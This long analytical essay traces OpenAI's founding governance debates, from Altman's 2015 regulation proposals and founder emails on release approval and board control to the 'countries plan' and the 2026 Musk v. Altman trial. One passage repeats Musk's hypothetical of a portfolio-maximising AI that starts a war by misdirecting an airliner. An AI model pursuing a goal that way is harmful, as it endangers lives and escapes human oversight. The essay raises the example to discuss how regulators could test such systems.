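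Xconomy reported in *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation, though Horvitz thought its research might help regulators see where rules made sense.

Racing did come up in January 2017, at a Future of Life Institute conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The participants' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) said that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The participants wanted the prosperity that AI creates to benefit all of humanity, and superintelligence to serve everyone "rather than one state or organization". They also wanted "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves. This resembles Altman's demand for human intervention in each round of self-improvement, but they did not say what the measures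 were or who would impose them.

The Asilomar AI Principles call for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers and a culture of transparency among developers. They also say it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. They do not require anyone to report a new capability, or even an accident. The Future of Life Institute kept only principles that at least 90% of the conference participants supported, which helps explain the general wording. A duty to report may have been proposed and dropped because a small minority objected, or nobody may have proposed one.

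A California resolution proposed in 2023 and since adopted supports all 23 Asilomar AI Principles as guiding values, according to AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

### Can a regulator judge capability without seeing methods?

Altman's idea of showing regulators what a system can do without revealing the methods behind it is plausible for narrow systems. A regulator can count how many pictures a program labels correctly without knowing how the program works. It helps if the regulator chooses the pictures, since a company that designs its own demonstration can leave out whatever looks bad.

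General systems are harder to test. Brockman told the senators that these would "require new ways to test and benchmark their performance", because they would combine many abilities and improvise. A demonstration can prove that such a system has a particular ability, but it can seldom rule out others.

According to GeekWire, Musk had given the governors the example of an AI whose goal was to maximise the value of a portfolio heavy in defence shares. It might start a war by sending an airliner over a conflict zone and tipping off one side that an enemy aircraft was coming. A regulator who watched this system pick shares might see only good returns.

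Knowing the methods also helps a regulator predict what a program will be able to do. A score alone does not show whether the program learned a skill or had seen the test questions before, or how much it would improve with ten times the computing power. Altman's own safeguards also depend on outsiders seeing some of the methods, because reviewers have to read the code. His rule against disclosing methods could therefore hold in full only until a developer reached the checkpoint. After that, independent reviewers might read the code and tell the agency only whether it passed, which would protect trade secrets fairly well. Companies may object to disclosing capabilities too, as in Clark's example of the self-driving car makers.

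Altman said demonstrations should happen "periodically", which avoids an argument about thresholds. But if companies report once a year, a system could become dangerous a month after one demonstration and go unobserved for the next eleven. In a fast takeoff, that would make the arrangement nearly useless.

The alternative is to report when a system reaches a milestone. The National Science and Technology Council had asked researchers how government might recognise that general AI was approaching. Their answers included a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person, which an official could check by watching. Other researchers suggested looking for a single method that replaced several older ones, or for progress in transfer learning, in which a program trained on one task (translating English into Spanish, say) quickly learns others, such as writing poetry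 in Russian. To check for these, an official would need to know something about AI methods or, for transfer learning, about how the program was trained.

A milestone is also useful only if the developer notices and reports it. The council recommended that companies do this but proposed no penalty for those that didn't.

Altman's footnote on when SMI might arrive contains the basis for a third kind of trigger, computing power. He assumed that a human brain has 100 trillion connections between neurons and that each neuron fires five times a second, or roughly 500 trillion signals a second. He suggested estimating when computers could simulate that activity. He did not propose the figure as a legal threshold, but a regulator could compare such a number with a company's hardware without running a test or reading any code. Later laws use computing power to decide which developers have duties.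 The measure is crude because a better algorithm can achieve the same ability with less computing power.

### What the public requests say about intentions

Altman's doubts about his own safeguards are a reason to take the essay seriously, because someone who only wanted to look responsible would have had little incentive to mention them. But he risked little by asking for regulation in 2015, because he did not yet have an AI laboratory and thought the technology was probably decades away.

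Brockman testified less than a year after OpenAI's launch, when Altman was its co-chair, and did not mention the new agency Altman had proposed. Altman may have changed his mind, OpenAI may have judged that senators would not want a regulator, or his colleagues may never have agreed with him. The published statements are consistent with all three explanations.

Musk asked for regulation while he co-chaired OpenAI. Higgins, in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, quoted him as saying that most AI companies would complain, but "not mine". CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reported that he also met several governors privately at the same meeting and that rules on selling cars directly to customers came up. KQED mentioned critics who thought his warnings were partly a way of promoting his brand. He could therefore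 gain from the speech even if nobody created an agency, though this doesn't make his warnings insincere, and he had been giving them for years.

Speeches and testimony also leave out whatever these men told officials in private. Altman and Musk discussed a separate letter on regulation in 2015, and its text has not been released.

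## What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about control

Altman and Musk discussed the letter on regulation while they were planning their own laboratory. Between May and November 2015, Altman sent Musk four successive ideas about who should control what the laboratory built. The founders argued about control again in 2017, when they wanted to turn OpenAI into a company, and this time the talks failed.

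### From a "Manhattan Project" to a second key

On 25 May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to recruit many of the 50 or so best people in the field, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A nonprofit would hold the technology so that it "belongs to the world", and the staff would earn about as much as at a successful start-up. Altman added that they would "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation".

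Altman wanted a private project that governments would regulate from outside, whereas the US government had run the original Manhattan Project itself, in secret. A nonprofit whose technology belonged to the world would still need people to make its decisions, and by 24 June he had a list of people to do this.

In the June plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. All five were known for their work in the technology business, and none was an AI researcher.

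Altman tried to limit conflicts of interest. He proposed paying researchers partly in Y Combinator shares, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built, and he thought that whoever ran the team should probably not be one of the governors. He did not say how the five governors would vote, who would replace one of them, or what anyone else could do if they chose badly.

The regulation letter was part of the same plan. Altman wanted to publish it after the laboratory was under way, with a message beginning "now that we are doing this". He was happy to leave Musk's name off it, and suspected that more people would support it once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all." A request for regulation is more convincing from someone the rules would bind, but the delay would also have let the laboratory get started before anyone was debating rules for it.

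By October Altman had proposed a separate check on releases, a "Safety Board", in an exchange about donations. Field summarises the exchange in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of trial exhibits compiled for The Verge. Altman and Musk would be the board's first two members, and up to three others might join over the following year. Altman called the board the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

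Requiring approval from both the laboratory's leaders and the safety board is useful when different people make up the two groups. But Altman and Musk expected to govern the laboratory as well as serve on the board, so at first they would have had a say in both approvals. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". The Tech Emails Files, an index of released correspondence, lists the same reply. Musk was apparently thinking about control over his money as well as over dangerous technology.

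On 20 November Altman moved the second approval for releases to the main board. He now planned a nonprofit with himself, Musk and Sutskever as directors, who would later elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

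The new version had some advantages. Bylaws bind a corporation, whereas an informal board may only be able to advise it. Sutskever understood the technology better than the other two. Researchers would also have known about the rule because it was in every contract, making it harder for a manager to skip the board quietly. But the new version removed the separation of roles, since the directors who raised the money and wanted an impressive launch would also decide whether the launch was too dangerous.

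The proposed clause applied only to releases, so OpenAI could have built a dangerous system and used it internally without asking the board. It also depended on staff recognising the danger, because they would have had no reason to bring the board a system they thought was harmless.

Musk replied that day without mentioning the clause. He objected that the laboratory sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and thought an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably work better.

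### The bylaws OpenAI adopted

OpenAI's bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016 without the consent clause. The company sent them to California's attorney general the next year with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The eleven pages of bylaws deal mostly with ordinary charity business, such as meetings, committees, grants and insurance. They require the directors to approve the chief executive's pay but have no specific approval requirement for dangerous technology.

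The board could still have stopped a release, because the bylaws OpenAI adopted put all of the corporation's activities under its direction. But Altman's clause would have required staff to ask the board and wait for an answer before a release, whereas the bylaws let a release go ahead unless a director heard about it in time and objected.

The bylaws also left little room for the safety board discussed in October. Only members of the board of directors could sit on a committee that exercised that board's powers. Outsiders could join an advisory committee, but it could only make recommendations.

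OpenAI may have put the clause in its employment contracts, or added it to the bylaws later. Two days after Altman's email, Brockman sent Musk the template for OpenAI's offer letters and named the other documents new staff would sign, including one on confidentiality and the ownership of inventions. The released emails do not include the text of these documents.

The attorney general received the registration form on 28 August 2017. It lists three directors, Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also nominally OpenAI's president. Sutskever, whom Altman had wanted on the board, is not listed. A meeting needed a majority of the whole board, and a decision needed a majority of the directors present, so any two of the three could have approved or stopped a release.

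In the form, OpenAI also told the attorney general that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way", although Sutskever had written privately in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less as AI got closer. In the certificate of incorporation attached to the form, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Field's summary of the certificate used at trial gives the same date, 8 December 2015, but describes OpenAI as seeking to "distribute" its technology and doesn't mention open source. The trial exhibit was probably a later, amended version.

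### The negotiation of 2017

The founders reopened the question of control because they needed money. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, which was still far more than donors had given. OpenAI later wrote that Musk and the others agreed that summer to set up a for-profit company.

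On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. The win led directly to talks about control. Musk wrote that night that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event."

Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, talked to Brockman and Sutskever later that month and sent Musk her notes. The two men would accept Musk's control for the first two or three years, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". They wanted a guarantee that power would be spread after that period, whatever happened to them. They also asked whether the others could overrule Musk if they all disagreed with him. According to Field, Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

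The talks continued anyway. A draft table of shareholdings from September gave Musk 51.2%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. But Brockman texted Zilis that, as he understood the proposal, "all the power rests with the board", so board seats would matter more than shares. Sutskever suggested that Musk have three seats and the other founders one each. With three of the six votes, Musk could have blocked a decision but would have needed another founder's vote to pass one.

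In an email of 13 September, Musk asked for a fourth seat, proposing that the first group of investors, in which he would hold a large majority, appoint four directors and ordinary shareholders elect the other three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 people, or more like 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, he would have "a 25% influence", which he called his minimum comfort level. Adding or removing a director would need the agreement of all but one of the existing directors.

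The table below shows what these terms would have meant, assuming that all four of Musk's seats are filled, that their holders vote with him, and that ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Musk's email does not give a rule for ordinary decisions.

| Directors | Musk's share of votes | Votes for an ordinary decision | Votes to add a director | What Musk's four votes could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
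| 7 | 57% | 4 | 6 | Carry any ordinary decision; block any new director |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 7 | Block any ordinary decision or new director |
| 9 | 44% | 5 | 8 | Block any new director |
| 12 | 33% | 7 | 11 | Block any new director |
| 16 | 25% | 9 | 15 | Block any new director |

Musk could have kept his 57% of the votes for as long as he liked. He would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth director joined, which fits his remark that his control would change quickly. But adding that director would have required six of the seven votes, and Musk had four. Even on a board of 16, he could have prevented the others from adding or removing anyone.

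The same rule gave the other founders some protection. Musk could not have packed the board with allies unless at least two of the three agreed, and he could not have removed one of them if the other two objected. They could have stopped him from strengthening his majority, but they could not have ended it.

The result depends on the assumptions. If Musk's appointees had been independent, the other six directors could have added a member against his wishes, but only if all six voted together, so one loyal appointee would have been enough to stop them. Musk also wrote that he did not expect to fill his seats immediately. If he had sat alone with the three founders, their three votes out of four would have been enough to add a fifth member. He could have prevented this by filling another of his seats.

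Musk also expected each new lead investor to get a seat, though the board would have to accept the individual. If the investors' contracts guaranteed them seats, Musk could have rejected one candidate after another but not abolished the seat. With his majority, he would presumably also have decided whether to take an investor's money.

Musk thought all this was unlikely to matter. In his experience, boards of good, smart people behave reasonably, and there is "basically never a real hardcore battle" decided by one vote. If everyone they had invited onto the board opposed them, he wrote, "we should probably lose." This is a fair description of many company boards, but it is less reassuring about a board that might decide what to do with AGI, where one decision could matter more than all the earlier ones. The proposal also lacked what Brockman and Sutskever had called non-negotiable, a date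 or event at which Musk's majority had to end.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

A week later, on 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He and Brockman had been close to accepting the structure, but now they wrote that it gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. They doubted this because he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

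Their main argument was that, whatever Musk intended, it was a bad idea to build a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could design another that ruled this out. They pointed out that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one.

They also answered Musk's claim that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Early on, a company may fail if it loses its best researchers, so a threat to resign can be effective. But they argued that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so their ability to leave would give them the least power when they most needed it.

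Musk had made a similar argument. In April 2016 he told an aide that it was wise to ensure that AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He had also complained to Brockman about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The arithmetic of the board supports Brockman and Sutskever's objection, but they did not describe the better structure they thought was possible. They argued in their email against giving control to any one founder, including Altman. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control sooner.

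Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the time stamps. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. "This is the final straw." He told them they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". He did not answer the argument about dictatorship. In a second message, he said his earlier offer was "no longer on the table".

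Musk had only one vote on the nonprofit's board, but he could put its budget at risk by withholding his donations. Field's list includes an August exchange in which his money manager, Jared Birchall, reported that he had held back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million. Musk told him to keep holding it.

Altman replied to the email that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* quotes another email from the trial, in which Altman "desperately" wanted the arrangement with Musk to work but did not think that "any one person should have control of the world's first AGI". He was open to letting Musk have control up to a certain milestone. A milestone could have set the end point that Musk's proposal lacked, although someone would have had to decide when OpenAI had reached it.

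The nonprofit survived, and Musk left its board in February 2018. By then he had told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed either a major expansion or a larger effort inside Tesla.

### Who heard about progress

The founders never agreed on who should hear about a breakthrough, but in practice Sutskever kept Musk informed. From June 2017, he sent Musk updates roughly every two weeks on the Dota software, a robot hand and the computing power each experiment used.

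Musk kept receiving news about OpenAI after he left to work on AI at Tesla. Around the time he left, Zilis asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". Musk told her to remain "close and friendly", and said he would try to move three or four of OpenAI's staff to Tesla. She later joined OpenAI's board.

Altman also wrote to Musk in December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model. He told Musk that the laboratory was making fast progress on language and hoped to generate short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the next year. Musk, a former co-chair who was building a rival effort, learned of this progress before the public did. Altman may have wanted to keep a donor friendly, but the emails show no sign that anyone considered the effect on competition.

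### The second key in practice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, who sat on the nonprofit's board at the time, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the directors in advance and that they found out on Twitter. According to press accounts, Microsoft also tested an OpenAI model on users in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had approved it, and nobody told the nonprofit's directors about that either.

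Toner linked such episodes to the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. According to Fortune (2024), she said he always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Its new chair, Bret Taylor, told the podcast that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for the dismissal. That finding does not address whether anyone had told the board about ChatGPT.

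Toner had fallen out with Altman before she voted to remove him, so she was not a neutral witness. Others made related complaints under oath. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

Altman's clause of November 2015 might not have helped in either case. ChatGPT was a new way to use a kind of model that OpenAI's customers already had, and OpenAI's staff could have decided in good faith that it did not threaten humanity. Microsoft, a partner, ran the test in India, and people could have disagreed about whether this counted as a release. A duty to tell the board about every launch and outside test would have covered both cases without requiring anyone to judge the danger first.

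Specialists also find that judgement difficult. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test for safety. Toner thought the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

OpenAI returned to the idea of a second check on releases a month after Altman's dismissal and rapid reinstatement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reports that new guidelines allowed the board to hold back a model even if the company's leaders thought it safe. This is weaker than the 2015 clause in one respect, because the board has to know about a decision to overrule it, while a rule requiring the board's consent stops the release until the board answers.

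By October 2025 there was again a body separate from the company. As OpenAI was completing its conversion into a for-profit company under the nonprofit, its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) made the Safety and Security Committee a committee of the nonprofit. The agreement also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain opposed the conversion, but in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) it called these terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal and understood them to let the nonprofit halt the release of a model.

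### The trial of 2026

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He asked the court to decide, among other things, what the founders had promised. Bloomberg Law reported that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the for-profit conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts.

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to reject Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment without a trial. Its lawyers argued that Musk had not made the cash donations to OpenAI himself, that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce, and that he had filed several of the claims after their two- or three-year legal deadlines. In January 2026 she refused and left the charitable-trust claim for a jury. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose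 Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she had described the evidence as unclear.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have that control pass to his children after his death. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that Altman also said the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI. This matches what Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the 2017 emails.

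Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued in closing that OpenAI had violated its founding charter by failing to open-source its technology or prioritize safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The certificate that OpenAI filed in California partly supports him. It includes a promise to seek to open-source technology "when applicable," which leaves OpenAI a great deal of freedom, and it does not mention safety.

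The nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal. He complained that the judge had given out "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

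Because jurors can find a claim late without deciding whether it is true, the verdict did not establish what the founders had promised or whether OpenAI had kept its promises. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, also described the central question as unanswered: whether OpenAI is a nonprofit dedicated to humanity or a corporation dedicated to its shareholders.

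### What the released emails leave out

The trial made many more documents public. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by three o'clock each day. But the two sides had chosen those exhibits to win a case about money and broken promises. The court later excluded some material, including a social media post by Murati, and limited the evidence about xAI, Musk's own AI company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers also made clear that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. Neither side had much reason to look for emails about whom OpenAI should warn if it built something dangerous.

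OpenAI published its selections with its own commentary. In its heading for Musk's board proposal, OpenAI wrote that he had demanded "absolute control", whereas Musk had written of "initial control" that would change quickly. The voting rules show why his colleagues worried that it might never change, but OpenAI treated the matter as settled in its heading and left readers to work this out from the email.

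The longer extracts from Brockman's private journal that OpenAI printed in January 2026 add context to those in Musk's court filing, including Brockman's hope of making the nonprofit work if it could raise enough money. They also include a November 2017 entry that does not help OpenAI much, in which Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out." He also wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they created a company three months later "then it was a lie". A journal records what one founder was thinking on one day, and the other founders may have disagreed or changed their minds.

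Altman's December 2018 update to Musk has a blacked-out passage right after the sentence about short stories and the dialogue bot. Altman may have written more there about what OpenAI's language models could do. Several other emails only arrange or follow up on phone calls, and Zilis's notes are her own summary of a conversation she described as a "random walk".

Copies of the founders' emails do not always match. In OpenAI's version, Altman wrote that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit in the same minute that Musk sent his angry reply. The court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* dates Altman's message to the following morning.

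Altman promised to put the board's consent into the bylaws, but the bylaws adopted six weeks later did not include it. The released emails don't explain the change, and this is their most important gap. Musk may have objected by telephone, a lawyer may have started from a standard form, or the founders may have thought that the board's general authority was enough.

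## What former staff say about OpenAI's plans for governments in 2017

The released emails contain very little about governments. The main exception is an email of 21 July 2017, in which Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about China's new national plan for AI. According to OpenAI's later summary, China wanted to match American AI research facilities by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Musk wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and thought this might be another reason to "change course".

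Brockman agreed completely. He wrote that OpenAI should remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit company working on AI and hardware in 2018. The third and last stage he listed was "Government project (when: ??)". In the legible part of the email, he did not name the government or say whether it would fund OpenAI, supervise it or take it over. He presumably meant the United States, since he was replying to a warning about China.

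The for-profit stage was already under way. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that, the day before, Sutskever had listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among OpenAI's next tasks. When OpenAI published Brockman's email in December 2024, its commentary mentioned the for-profit stage, which helped its case against Musk, but not the government project.

Former staff described some of the background in a long New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026. The reporters interviewed people who worked at OpenAI and read documents from the time. Their material included memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

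### Hedley's coalition

Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, in 2017. In an early PowerPoint presentation, Hedley told OpenAI's executives how they might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. One possibility was a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO to ensure that the technology was used safely.

Other people were also worried about cooperation that year. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017), a white paper based on a policy workshop, named cooperation in the years before AGI as one of three high-risk areas, along with cybersecurity and near-term problems. But the workshop's organisers mainly wanted to start a discussion, whereas Hedley was suggesting an institution.

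NATO is an odd model for preventing an arms race, because it is an alliance against outsiders and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. A similar body for AI might stop Western laboratories from racing each other but leave them racing Chinese ones. I. J. Good's 1962 proposal avoided this problem by giving a single machine to the United Nations, but it required every major government to agree, whereas Hedley's plan could have started with a few companies.

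Hedley told the reporters that Brockman did not understand how a coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors. Hedley remembered Brockman repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Hedley is the only source for the quotation, but the emails confirm that the founders were thinking about money. On 12 July, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that funding was the biggest thing outside their direct control.

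### The countries plan

According to Farrow and Marantz, Brockman made a counterproposal that staff came to call the "countries plan". OpenAI would get rival governments, including China's and Russia's, to compete to fund it, possibly through a bidding war. Hedley was aghast. He summed up the premise as admitting that AI might be the most destructive technology ever invented, then asking "what if we sold it to Putin?"

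Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that Brockman's goal was to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate.

The table below illustrates this with two governments and invented numbers. Funding OpenAI costs a government 1 point. If only one government funds OpenAI, it gains an advantage worth 2 points and the other loses 2. If both pay, neither gains an advantage.

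| Illustration only | B does not fund | B funds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not fund** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| **A funds** | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B does not pay, A gains 1 point by paying. If B pays, A loses 1 point by paying too, but 2 points by refusing. So A should pay either way, and so should B. Both governments then pay OpenAI and lose a point, and neither gets ahead of the other. Clark also said that the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous", which corresponds to the 2-point loss in the table.

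The scheme works only if falling behind is worse for a government than paying, which would have been hard to prove in 2017. Sutskever estimated that month that Google's Brain team had about 100,000 graphics processors. OpenAI had 600. A government that wanted to lead in AI could have gone to Google or built its own laboratory. The US government might also have stopped an American organisation from selling such technology to Russia.

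Governments A and B could also agree not to pay, and if each could check that the other kept its word, both would stay at zero. An international body like the one Hedley suggested could help them do this. Hedley wanted to help competitors out of a race that none of them could safely leave on its own. The countries plan, as Clark described it, would have created such a race and charged governments to take part.

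A bidding war would work differently from Clark's prisoner's dilemma. In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays and gets the goods. One government might then have had sole control of AGI, although Brockman and Sutskever insisted that summer that no one person should have it. If every government paid and received the same technology, power would be more evenly spread, but more governments would have a dangerous system. Former staff described both versions, so OpenAI's leaders may never have settled on one.

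Farrow and Marantz report that executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor and that staff heard the details at a company meeting. A junior researcher remembered thinking the plan was insane. Several employees then talked about quitting, and the executives abandoned it. Hedley believed that Altman always cared more about losing staff than about the danger of starting a war between great powers.

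Hedley was guessing at Altman's motives, but the threat to leave would have been serious because OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017, by Sutskever's count, and they were hard to replace. They could make the threat only because somebody had told them about the plan, which the executives could have kept between themselves and the donor.

### How serious the plan was

OpenAI called the former employees' description "ridiculous". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* quotes the company as saying that "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman says he was not serious.

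Both sides agree that people at OpenAI discussed arrangements involving several governments, but they disagree about the purpose and how far the discussion went. A fund that several governments pay into could fit either description, depending on whether they pay because they agreed to share the cost or because each is afraid of being left out.

Farrow and Marantz cite interviews and records from the time for both Brockman's proposal and their finding that executives became more excited about it. This is better evidence than recollection alone, and a conversation with a donor would be hard to explain if the proposal was a joke. The blogger Zvi, who quotes much of the article in *OpenAI #16*, thought the reporters sometimes framed events to look suspicious, but he found this part well documented. Readers have to rely on the reporters' description of these records, though they can read Brockman's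 "government project" email themselves.

Accounts of the conversations rely on memory. Hedley's presentation was a document, but Hedley is the source for what Brockman said about it. The best-known line of the story, "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not for A.I.?", is even weaker evidence, because Hedley was describing what the thinking seemed to be. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan to Pit World* put a version of the line in quotation marks below the headline, where a reader could easily take it for Brockman's own words.

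The dates are also uncertain. Farrow and Marantz write that the executives dropped the plan later the same month, but Landymore, retelling their article, writes that it lasted for months. The New Yorker describes Clark as OpenAI's policy director at the time, but Clark gave his title as Strategy and Communications Director when he testified to Congress in April 2018. The magazine may have used a later title for convenience, or some of the discussions may have happened after 2017.

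A version of the story had appeared two years before the New Yorker article. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had heard "from multiple people" about a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. He had joined OpenAI years after the events and said he had not seen "the memo", so someone had evidently told him there was one. In *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, Al-Sibai quoted a statement in which OpenAI disagreed in general terms with Aschenbrenner's account of its work. Al-Sibai also asked the company specifically about the bidding war.

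Aschenbrenner's interview makes it unlikely that anyone invented the story for The New Yorker. It adds little else, since he may have heard the story from the same people who later spoke to Farrow and Marantz. Some of the witnesses also have reasons to think badly of OpenAI. Clark works for its competitor Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner was in a dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal. OpenAI has just as much reason to play the plan down. Its leaders probably considered the idea for some weeks and treated it as more than a joke, but never made an offer to a government.

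### Altman's meetings with intelligence officials

In the summer of 2017, Altman met US intelligence officials. According to Farrow and Marantz, he warned them of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could keep up only with billions of dollars in government money. When the officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in several later meetings. After one of them, he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but he never did.

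Altman said that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way", which does not rule out a similar warning in other words. The account appears to rest on what officials remembered, and after nine years people can easily confuse "China has a big AI plan" with "China has a secret AGI project". They are less likely to misremember whether evidence ever arrived, although Altman could have sent it to someone else.

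One official looked into the claim and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Landymore took this to mean that Altman had made it all up. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, wrote that the intelligence agencies had found no evidence of such a programme. That wording is safer, because Altman could have believed an unchecked rumour and still used it as a sales pitch.

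China did have a large AI programme, announced publicly that July. According to OpenAI's summary, it was meant to support farming, manufacturing, homeland security and surveillance, which is very different from a crash project to build AGI. Altman may have made the public plan sound more alarming than it was, or he may have been talking about something else, particularly if his first meeting took place before the announcement.

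Musk's email about the Chinese plan shows that at least one founder worried about China in private, when he was not trying to persuade an official. But Musk feared that China would take what OpenAI developed. If he was right, OpenAI needed better security before a bigger budget, because spending billions on research it could not protect would also fund China's progress. Altman reportedly claimed that China had its own project and was ahead or catching up, which was a much better argument for giving OpenAI money.

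Altman was asking the government for something on the scale of Sutskever's $10 billion ceiling for AGI hardware, when OpenAI's next step would have cost less than $20 million. On 12 July Sutskever put the cost of the 5,000 processors he wanted at no more than $12 million, plus $5 million or $6 million to run them over the next year.

Claims that China was racing to build AGI were still common, and disputed, long afterwards. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the idea of an escalating race between China and the US "a powerful, yet misleading narrative", and argued that China was putting its long-term development first.

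### Advice from someone who wants money

Two years earlier, Altman had publicly asked for government officials to watch AI companies' progress. In the published accounts of his meetings, he told officials about China's progress instead. A claim about a secret foreign project is much harder for officials to check than one about OpenAI's own software, which they can ask to see running. The person making the claim can also always attribute the lack of evidence to the project's secrecy.

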